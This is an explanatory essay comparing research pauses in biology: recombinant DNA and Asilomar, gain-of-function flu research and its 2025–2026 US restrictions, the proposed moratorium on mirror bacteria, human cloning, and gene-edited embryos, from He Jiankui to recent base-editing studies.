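Academic biologists should find it easier than rival governments to pause research together, because they publish their results, attend the same conferences and depend on a few large funders. They have tried in three fields. In 1974 they halted some kinds of genetic engineering, then resumed within a year under safety rules. Since 2012 flu researchers and the US government have repeatedly stopped and restarted experiments that make viruses spread more easily. Since 2024 many biologists have argued that nobody should build mirror bacteria, which would be made from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life and which no laboratory can yet produce.

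### The 1974 letter and Asilomar

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined DNA from different sources and got bacteria to copy it. The result, called recombinant DNA, offered a possible way to make human hormones in bacteria. But most laboratories used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain could escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance.

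Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* traces the alarm to a conference where Cohen presented his work and participants then held an extra session on its promise and dangers. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a committee to study the problem. In July 1974 that committee, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new drug resistance, or put DNA from animal viruses into them.

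The letter had no legal force, and anyone who ignored it might have beaten the rest of the field to an important result. As far as anyone knows, nobody ignored it. The drug company Eli Lilly also halted its work. It helped that Cohen, Boyer and Berg had all signed, since they were among the people best placed to do the experiments. The letter also promised an international meeting within months, so scientists who complied lost only a little time.

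About 140 people came to that meeting, at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. This ended the full pause after seven months. The organisers had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

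In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines. These defined four grades of laboratory, from P1 to P4, and required NIH to certify the vectors (small pieces of DNA that carry genes into bacteria) used in riskier experiments. Scientists with NIH funding had to follow the guidelines, but companies could choose whether to do so.

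### The race for the insulin gene

Insulin was an obvious first product. People with diabetes relied on insulin from pigs and cattle, and according to *The New Insulin* in Invention & Technology, fear of a shortage made government and academic leaders friendlier to genetic engineering. Three groups led the field in 1977. William Rutter and Howard Goodman ran one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Walter Gilbert ran another at Harvard. The third was Genentech, a small company that Boyer had helped found the year before.

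Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a vector that NIH had not yet certified. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, had used the same vector for a rat growth hormone gene. Rutter discussed the problem with a deputy director of NIH, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed his insulin bacteria. On 18 April NIH certified a different vector, which Ullrich used to clone the gene again, although it was less effective and less safe than the first. Rutter and Goodman announced the success on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt.

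The breach therefore delayed UCSF by about nine weeks, but the group still beat Harvard to the rat gene. Rules that generally protect the public can also fail to do so in a particular case, since complying here meant switching to a less safe vector.

The story came out that autumn, and in October The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that the experiment had created no hazard, but that scientists in the field were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly under such strict rules. A Harvard group doing similar experiments was taking considerably longer. Competition can tempt people to break a pause, but it can also help enforce one, because rivals who obey the rules have good reason to look closely at anyone who seems unaffected by them.

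Harvard's difficulties were partly local. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had stopped the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA work for seven months in 1976 and 1977, and the university had not finished its own P3 laboratory. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that Gilbert had borrowed one from the nearby Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a year. In July 1978 his team produced bacteria that made rat proinsulin, a modified form of insulin.

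Human insulin was harder to clone, because the guidelines required the highest grade of containment for copying human genes. Gilbert took his team to Porton Down, the British government's former centre for biological weapons research. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he remembers flying over with "essentially a laboratory in a kit". The trip failed because rat DNA had contaminated the team's material, and they had cloned the rat gene again.

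Genentech made human insulin without using a gene taken from human cells. Chemists had known the sequence of insulin's 51 amino acids since the 1950s, so Genentech's partners at the City of Hope hospital could work out a DNA sequence that would code for them and build it from chemicals. The strict rules on human genes applied to DNA taken from human cells, which might carry something unexpected. They did not apply to a short artificial gene, which did not carry that risk. Genentech put genes for the insulin molecule's two chains into separate bacteria, joined the products, and had human insulin in August 1978. Eli Lilly began selling it in the 1980s.

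### What the rules did to the race

The guidelines slowed the two university groups but left Genentech's route open, so they redirected the race instead of stopping it. That was probably good for safety here, because the artificial gene was more predictable than a natural one. But guidelines can also redirect a race to a more dangerous route that they don't cover, since competitors will look for any way to keep working.

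The rules were not the only reason Genentech won. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) warns against treating the three groups as competitors in a single race, because they had different goals. University biologists studying how cells read natural genes could learn little from an artificial one. Genentech had no income and needed a product, so it might well have built the gene from chemicals even without the NIH guidelines.

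Rivalry also put pressure on the rules. Scientists complained that colleagues elsewhere could do experiments in an ordinary laboratory that they could do only at Porton Down, and the prospect of cheap insulin gave politicians a reason to listen. NIH substantially revised the guidelines in December 1978, then revised them about every three months for the next few years. By the early 1980s it had exempted most common experiments from the strict requirements.

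Relaxing the rules also had a scientific basis. Researchers had tested whether recombinant bacteria were especially dangerous, and neither the tests nor several years of experience turned up the disasters people had feared in 1974. The pause had given researchers time to run those tests, and the evidence then allowed the rules to be relaxed without anyone breaking a promise.

Oversight lasted much longer than the pause. Later versions of the 1976 guidelines still governed this work 50 years on, when NIH proposed in August 2026 to replace them. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all biological hazards, whether or not they involved recombinant DNA, and would drop some requirements for low-risk research.

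### Flu viruses that spread between ferrets

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan separately created versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties are called gain-of-function research.

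In December 2011 an American government advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that might help someone repeat the work. It changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and the journals published both papers within three months. The board could only advise, and by the time it did, the viruses already existed and dozens of people knew roughly how the scientists had made them.

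Researchers and governments have ordered three halts since then:

| Halt | Who had to stop | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium, January 2012 | The 39 flu researchers who signed it, and others who chose to join | One year | The signatories decided it had served its purpose |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Federally funded projects on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | Three years and two months | A new government review process |
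| Executive order, May 2025 | Federally funded projects on any pathogen that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research | Until agencies put the 2026 policy into practice | A permanent funding ban, with review of doubtful cases |

Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed the 2012 moratorium, which was initially planned to last only 60 days so that they could explain the benefits of the work and governments could discuss it. They expected to go back to their experiments, as the signatories of the 1974 letter had, but unlike those signatories they had already done the most controversial ones. They were confident that the work should continue and were not waiting to find out whether it was safe.

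The government imposed the 2014 pause, which The Scientist attributed to a handful of safety lapses at federal laboratories. Workers at one laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff at another found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these lapses involved a virus that scientists had made more transmissible, but they weakened the claim that the best laboratories did not make such mistakes. NIH soon exempted some of the paused projects, and in December 2017 it lifted the pause and sent the riskiest proposals to a new review panel. *Science* reported in 2019 that the panel had approved bird flu projects in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. Seven years of argument had delayed the work and added a layer of review, but neither scientist had given it up.

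### Would nature get there first?

Supporters of these experiments often argue that flu viruses will keep mutating in nature even if the research is banned. H5N1 mutates constantly as it spreads among birds, and it reached American dairy cattle in 2024. If it is going to become transmissible between people, supporters want to know the warning signs in advance, so that health officials can watch for them and vaccine makers can prepare.

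This resembles the argument that a careful developer should build a technology before a reckless one does, with nature in place of the reckless developer. But an AI company or government that wins a race may discourage its rival or gain some protection from it, whereas creating a transmissible virus in a laboratory does not stop another from evolving in birds. The laboratory adds a second source of danger to the natural one. The experiment therefore lowers the total risk only if the knowledge it provides prevents more harm than an accident would be expected to cause.

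Critics doubt that the knowledge is worth much. When President Trump signed the 2025 order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that such research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might start one through a leak (Reason, 2025). A virus can also evolve in many ways, so the version that scientists create may not be the one that emerges in nature.

Estimates of the risk that a laboratory accident will start a pandemic differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated from past records that a high-containment laboratory has about two accidental infections per thousand years of work. They put the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does the work. Fouchier replied that his laboratory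 took far more precautions than the average one in those records, and calculated that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

If H5N1 has a 1% chance each year of starting a pandemic naturally, a year's research in one laboratory would have to cut that danger by a hundredth to be worth the risk at Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate, and by a tenth at their higher one. At Fouchier's estimate, almost any benefit would be enough. His figure is hard to believe because it leaves very little room for unforeseen mistakes, such as the forgotten smallpox vials. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures may be too high for a laboratory that vaccinates its staff and isolates them after an exposure. Judging whether the research is worth the risk also requires an estimate of how much the knowledge helps, which neither calculation can provide.

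Microbiologists also worry about losing other research along with these few experiments. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of banning research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

### From a pause to a ban

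Under the executive order of May 2025, new restrictions were due within a few months, but they took more than fourteen. In September 2025 the magazine Reason complained that the deadlines had passed and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

Meanwhile the order had stopped research that few people considered risky. The pause was worded so loosely that it affected tuberculosis researchers, who had never been part of the dispute over flu. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says the government paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis grants among those affected. A letter from a deputy director of NIH listed another 172 awards of various kinds for possible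 suspension. According to ASM, some of the halted experiments had been standard practice in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years, without accidents.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaces the pause with a lasting ban on federal funding. It lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might produce one can go ahead if a new independent body recommends it. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, as can their institutions.

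Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026). He reads the policy as prohibiting work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and he likes that it makes each lead scientist responsible for spotting danger. But it takes judgement to decide whether a bad outcome is a "substantial risk" or a mere possibility. A footnote makes the boundary even less clear, because it instructs reviewers to weigh the possible medical benefits of research that the policy's main text appears to ban.

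This may be why Lipsitch, who wanted stricter controls, says in Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. But the official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says the policy is not meant to hold back basic research and allows the development of essential medical products.

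The new rules take effect in stages. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 120 days, until mid-November, to publish guidance, and 90 days to set up the review body. Projects that NIH has flagged stay paused until the guidance and the review body are both in place. The policy itself is inconsistent about the deadline for the guidance, giving 120 days in one place and 180 in another.

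The ban also does not bind privately funded laboratories that take no federal money, although the government "strongly encouraged" them to adopt similar checks and warned that refusing might affect their chances of future funding. Binding them would require a new law. Foreign governments can still fund the research the ban prohibits. A future president could withdraw the policy as easily as this one replaced the 2024 policy.

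### A warning about something nobody can build

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Biologists have built mirror versions of single molecules for decades, and some hoped to eventually assemble a whole mirror cell.

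In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Two were Nobel laureates, and several had considered creating mirror organisms a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. One of these was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her research towards mirror cells.

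They argue that because living things recognise one another by shape, the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably be unable to attack a mirror bacterium. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to notice it, and most antibiotics would not fit their targets. It would find less food than ordinary bacteria, but it might find enough to live on. Doctors could develop mirror antibiotics, but these would work less well in a patient whose immune system was not fighting the infection, and nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes the *Science* article as saying that "pervasive lethal infections" in a large share of plant and animal species could not be ruled out.

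Nobody has observed any of this, because no mirror cell exists. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from the same month, accepts that mirror bacteria could be a much smaller threat, or none. Dr Perrin, a critic quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), thought the warning should have said more about how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for a bacterium to cause disease, and how many drugs doctors already have. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers said the reversed shapes that hide a mirror bacterium might also make it worse at infecting normal cells.

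These are good reasons to doubt the worst predictions, but they don't give anyone much reason to build mirror bacteria. The useful products come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. Recombinant DNA was different because the feared organisms were also the ones that would make insulin.

### Meetings, statements and a footnote

The warning led to a long series of meetings. At a conference in February 2025 to mark 50 years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Think Global Health describes plans for further conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, with support from a new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes a meeting in Washington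 that brought together scientists, biosafety officers and congressional staff. The US National Academies also held a workshop and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

Official responses varied in strength. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" in March 2026 and proposed a global forum to work out rules. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. The article also quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the warning.

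The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) suggested a gradual approach, in which scientists and funders first negotiate a code of conduct and promise not to create mirror bacteria, and governments take firmer measures later. The United States already bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, because its 2026 policy counts it as dangerous gain-of-function research. The entire prohibition is in one short footnote and, like the rest of the policy, does not cover privately funded research. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror life.

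### Where the line should go

Nearly everyone in this debate wants research on mirror molecules to continue. Enzymes cannot easily break down these molecules, so drugs made from them can last much longer in the body than ordinary drugs. The Straits Times gives the example of etelcalcetide, which doctors prescribe to dialysis patients and which consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid.

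This useful work is also part of the route to a mirror bacterium. Better methods for making large mirror proteins would help both a drug company and anyone trying to build a mirror cell. Banning only the finished organism would leave the drug company free to work, but would also let a determined team complete every step except the last. Banning the important intermediate steps would give more protection but hold back more work that could help patients. Some scientists therefore oppose a ban at this stage, and those who support one disagree about where it should begin. The Straits Times suggests watching several stages along the route, increasing scrutiny as researchers start to combine them, and adjusting the boundaries as the science changes.

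Advances in ordinary biology also make mirror cells easier to build. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled SpudCell, a synthetic cell made from non-living components that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It uses normal molecules and is not fully alive. But the skills needed to build it would also help someone build a mirror version, and a blanket ban on such research would be hard to justify. Mirror cells can therefore become steadily easier to make even if everyone observes a moratorium on making them. In a passage quoted by BBC Science Focus, the UN's advisers said that more kinds of people might try as the cost falls.

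### Stopping before it works

Biologists called the three halts at different stages of the research. When Berg's committee wrote its letter, the basic technique had worked for about a year and many laboratories were ready to use it. The flu researchers stopped after they had made the viruses and written the papers. The mirror-life warning came when its authors thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that making one would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars.

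The timing of a pause affected how much researchers had to give up. Gilbert's team had spent years on insulin and could see its rivals catching up, so every month of delay hurt. Adamala gave up only a distant possibility and could apply her skills to ordinary synthetic cells. No company's income depends on mirror bacteria, and no scientist is about to lose priority for building the first one. A government that bans funding for them has hardly any projects to cancel, whereas the 2025 order on dangerous pathogens interrupted experiments, and the people running them protested.

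An early halt also keeps dangerous knowledge from being created. The argument over the ferret papers was so hard to settle because two laboratories already had the knowledge, and the only choice left was whether to share it. If nobody works out how to build a mirror bacterium, nobody will have to censor the method or guard samples.

But a halt also limits what people can learn about the danger. Experiments with recombinant DNA produced the evidence that led to looser rules on it. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules, but they can't answer some of the most important questions with certainty, such as whether a mirror bacterium would spread in soil or in an animal, unless someone builds one. Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition would end if research showed that mirror life was safe, but the prohibition rules out the most convincing research. The moratorium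 could therefore last indefinitely even if the fear behind it is mistaken. This seems acceptable for mirror bacteria, because so little depends on having them. The loss would be much greater for a technology that might cure diseases.

It is also too soon to count the mirror-life moratorium as a success. Nobody has broken it, but making a mirror bacterium is not yet possible. The 1974 pause asked people to give up experiments they could have done immediately, so seven months of compliance is in some ways better evidence of restraint than two years without a mirror bacterium. The incentive to break the moratorium will grow as the work gets cheaper. If the cost started at $500 million and halved every four years, it would fall to about $16 million after 20 years, which a single wealthy donor could pay. AI might shorten that period. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that a sufficiently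 powerful model could greatly speed up the creation of a mirror bacterium.

An early start does allow time to put controls in place before anyone has a reason to fight them. The Straits Times recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. This could work well for mirror life while mirror-image components remain rare, because an unusually large order would stand out. It would work less well once drug companies were buying them by the kilogram. Berg's committee didn't have this option, because by 1974 any competent laboratory could already get what it needed.

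## Human cloning and embryo editing

Laboratories have already made cloned and gene-edited human embryos, whereas nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. Only the edited embryos are known to have developed into children. Both techniques need human eggs and a willing fertility clinic. Most people disapprove of cloning a child, but many would accept editing an embryo to prevent a serious disease.

### Cloning after Dolly

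In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's udder cell. They had put the cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and another ewe had carried the embryo. They tried this with 277 eggs and got one lamb.

Several people soon said they would clone a child. Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, announced his plan within a year. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos started a joint project in 2001, and Antinori later claimed that a patient was pregnant with a clone. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It never let independent scientists test her DNA, and nobody has verified any of these claims.

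Scientists with better credentials made real progress, though not towards a human birth. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them. In January 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, which showed that the method could produce a living primate.

### Why nobody has cloned a child

The law is only a small part of the explanation. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries have also banned it, but the United States never passed a federal ban. The House of Representatives approved one twice, but the Senate did not. Hardly any politicians wanted cloned babies, but they disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research too. The same dispute reduced a proposed United Nations treaty to a non-binding declaration in 2005. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)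 said that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission, but would-be cloners talked openly of working in other countries.

Disgust at human cloning was widespread, and in 2001 about nine in ten Americans told Gallup it was morally wrong. Public opinion can't stop a determined person with a private laboratory, but it probably kept away the people who could have made cloning work. A scientist like Mitalipov had a career and funding to lose, so the attempts were left to people with less skill and less reputation at stake.

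Poor safety is a stronger explanation. The Shanghai team got its two healthy monkeys by putting 79 embryos, made from the cells of a fetus, into 21 surrogate mothers. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, it put 181 embryos into 42 surrogates, and the only two babies born died soon afterwards. Anyone who wants to clone a living adult would need to use adult cells. Few doctors would ask dozens of women to carry pregnancies with those odds, and few women would agree.

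Demand for human cloning is also low. Most infertile couples can have a child through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), if necessary with donated eggs or sperm, and cloning offers them only a copy of one parent. Some pet owners pay an American company about $50,000 to clone a dog, which suggests that some grieving parents might want a cloned child if it were safe, but nobody has had to give up a large market by not cloning people. Research cloning also lost much of its appeal after 2007, when scientists learned to make similar stem cells from ordinary human skin.

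Human cloning is weak evidence of restraint, because most of those who could have cloned a person gave up very little by not doing so. But it does show that research on embryos need not lead to a birth. Laboratories have been able to clone human embryos for 13 years, and as far as anyone knows, no cloned child has been born.

### The first edited embryos

Embryo editing has more to offer than cloning, because it might spare a child a serious disease. The best-known tool is CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place. In April 2015 a team at Sun Yat-sen University in China reported its first use on human embryos. The team chose 86 embryos that could never have developed into babies and tried to repair a gene that causes a blood disorder. The repair worked in only a few, and the tool also changed DNA in the wrong places.

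That December an international summit in Washington supported further laboratory research. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies was more permissive, saying that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions.

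### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui, a physicist by training who worked at a university in Shenzhen, went ahead without any such agreement. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and used CRISPR in their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. According to the Associated Press, he used 11 embryos in six attempts before one woman became pregnant with twins. Their birth became public in November 2018, just before a second summit, held in Hong Kong.

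The twins had little to gain from the editing. Clinics can wash sperm to prevent a father from passing on HIV, so their parents did not need gene editing to have healthy children. One twin still had a working copy of CCR5 and could probably catch HIV like anyone else. Neither had the natural mutation that protects some people, and He Jiankui could not be sure the mutations he created would have the same effect. The consent form described the experiment as a project to develop an AIDS vaccine.

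He Jiankui kept the experiment from the public, but a fair number of people knew about or suspected it. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, was present when some of the couples consented. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want to hear more, but he stayed on as an adviser for months. Several scientists in California also knew that He wanted to try such an experiment, and some had tried to talk him out of it. Nobody alerted the public or, as far as is known, the Chinese authorities. They had no obvious office to report the plan to, and each person could assume that private disapproval was enough.

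In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. By then a third edited child had been born to another couple. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

### Did he do it to be first?

The court said He Jiankui had acted for fame and profit. His own statements partly support this. MIT Technology Review found an ethics document in which his team said it hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive field and predicted its work would surpass the invention of IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize. He told the Associated Press he felt a strong responsibility "not just to make a first, but also make it an example".

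He also cited the stigma that people with HIV face in China, and said in a video that families needed the technology and that he was willing to take criticism for them. In the same video he recalled the panic over the first IVF baby in 1978, which faded as people saw healthy children. He seems to have believed that a successful first case would win over the public, whereas the 2015 summit had called for public agreement beforehand.

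He Jiankui's choice of gene is better evidence of his motives than any of these statements, which he made to win approval or defend himself. Someone whose main aim was to help a family with no alternative would have had to repair a disease gene, and CRISPR is much better at breaking genes than at repairing them. Disabling CCR5 was the quickest way to produce an edited baby for a purpose he could describe as medical.

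He Jiankui's wish to be first probably explains his haste and his choice of target better than it explains why he wanted to edit embryos at all. No one has identified a close rival. Many laboratories had the skill, and He went ahead because he judged the benefits far more favourably than the others did, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. In 2023, after his release from prison, he told The Guardian that he had done it "too quickly".

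### The scientist who asked permission

In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told *Nature* that he wanted to repeat He Jiankui's experiment, this time with mothers who had HIV, and hoped to begin before the end of the year. He then switched to a form of inherited deafness. The medical argument for this was better than He Jiankui's, because if both parents are deaf from the same recessive mutation, all their embryos will inherit the condition, leaving no healthy one to select. Critics replied that deafness is not fatal and that a deaf child can have a cochlear implant.

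Rebrikov said he would not start a pregnancy without official approval. In October 2019 the Russian health ministry said it would be premature to produce gene-edited babies, in line with advice from the World Health Organization, and he has not reported any pregnancy since. The refusal was effective because Rebrikov had asked first, whereas He Jiankui had not given the Chinese government a chance to refuse.

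As of July 2026, He Jiankui was still the only researcher known to have edited embryos for a pregnancy (McCarthy, 2026, *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*). His imprisonment and disgrace may have deterred others, as may the finding that CRISPR damages embryos even more than researchers had realised in 2018.

### The companies

Interest revived in 2025, this time among investors. Preventive, Lucas Harrington's San Francisco company, announced that it had raised $30 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's backers included Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. It also reported that Preventive had looked at countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates.

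Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names two other companies that were considering edited pregnancies, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics, originally called the Manhattan Project, closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a "co-founder conflict", so neither the law nor public opposition stopped it. Tie soon launched a replacement, Origin Genomics.

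NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* describes Origin's work at its laboratory in New York. Origin's scientists take stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases and test whether various editing tools can correct the mutation. Tie says the company is moving slowly, with independent oversight, and hopes to collect enough evidence to persuade Congress to change the law. She also argues that if the technology can be shown to be safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it.

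Cost is part of the founders' argument. Gene therapies for children and adults often cost millions of dollars per patient because the treatment has to reach a huge number of cells. Undark reports Harrington's 2024 estimate that editing an embryo might cost only a few thousand dollars. The patient's descendants would also inherit the correction and need no treatment, but they would inherit mistakes in the same way. If an error affects one copy of a gene throughout the body, each of that person's children has a 50% chance of inheriting it.

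### What the Columbia study found

Better tools are one reason for the new interest. A base editor changes a single letter of DNA and cuts only one of the two strands. Chinese researchers tried one on discarded embryos in 2017 (Li, Liu and colleagues, *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos*). In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University released a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by other scientists, that compared a base editor with CRISPR at the same places in the DNA of human embryos.

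In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (2026), Jerabek, Kim and colleagues targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin. They counted about two dozen chromosome breaks at the target sites in 23 cells from embryos treated with CRISPR, and none in 117 cells from base-edited embryos. When they injected the base editor as a protein, 8 of 25 embryos developed for several days, and the team grew stem cells from three of them. When they injected it as messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making the protein, all 19 embryos stopped growing early.

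The intended edit did not reach every cell. Seven of the nine embryos the team checked cell by cell were mosaics, meaning their cells differed at the target site. The number of stray edits depended on the guide, the piece of RNA that leads the editor to its target. The PCSK9 guide caused hardly any, but the haemoglobin guide led to edits at 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites. At the most affected site, about 37% of the DNA the team read had changed.

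Mosaic embryos are a serious problem for clinics. Doctors test an embryo by removing a few cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta. In a mosaic embryo, those cells may carry the correction while the cells that form the child do not. Jerabek and colleagues think editing might have to happen within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation, before the embryo copies its DNA. They call clinical use premature.

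The results looked somewhat worse when *Nature* published the study in September. The preprint had reported no large deletions after base editing. The published study reported some, though they occurred much less often than with CRISPR, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). The title also no longer included the words "without chromosomal alterations". AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026) gives it as *Highly efficient base editing at PCSK9 and normal human embryo development*. A company that had relied on the preprint to start a pregnancy would have underestimated the danger.

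### Research or a first step?

Egli's team said it wanted to learn how embryos repair their DNA. This is reasonable to study because many IVF embryos stop growing within days, and DNA damage is a likely cause. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that a separate team, led by Kathy Niakan at Cambridge, used base editing to find out what the gene NANOG does in early development. Neither team transferred an embryo into a woman's uterus.

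Some scientists were still uneasy. Alexis Komor, who helped to invent base editing, told *Scientific American* that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). She also suggested that Egli's team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Any such agreement can't have covered all editing of embryos in the laboratory, because the 2015 summit had approved of that research and American teams, including Egli's, had been doing it with CRISPR for years.

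Her concern about where the work leads is harder to dismiss, because companies that sell embryo tests are involved in it. Three of the preprint's authors worked for one of these companies, Genomic Prediction, which also did some of the analysis. Tangermann reports that another, Nucleus Genomics, is supporting the research. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) names the Czech institute's technology-transfer office and a related foundation as funders of the published study, so Nucleus is probably funding the next stage of the work. A company that already helps parents choose among embryos would have an obvious use for a way to alter them.

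None of this makes the results less reliable, but the same experiment can both answer a question about DNA repair and bring the birth of an edited baby closer, whatever the scientist intended. Egli told The New York Times (2026) that scientists could supply the data for a public discussion and should then let others take over.

### How many families need editing?

For most couples with an inherited disease, there is already a safer option. A clinic can make several embryos by IVF, test them, and transfer one without the disease. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant mutation, such as the one for Huntington's disease, each embryo has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If both parents are healthy carriers of a recessive disease, such as cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 25% chance of being affected. The chance that selection fails because every embryo is affected falls quickly as the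 number of embryos rises:

| Embryos available to test | All affected, dominant disease | All affected, recessive disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 4 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 2% | 0.02% |

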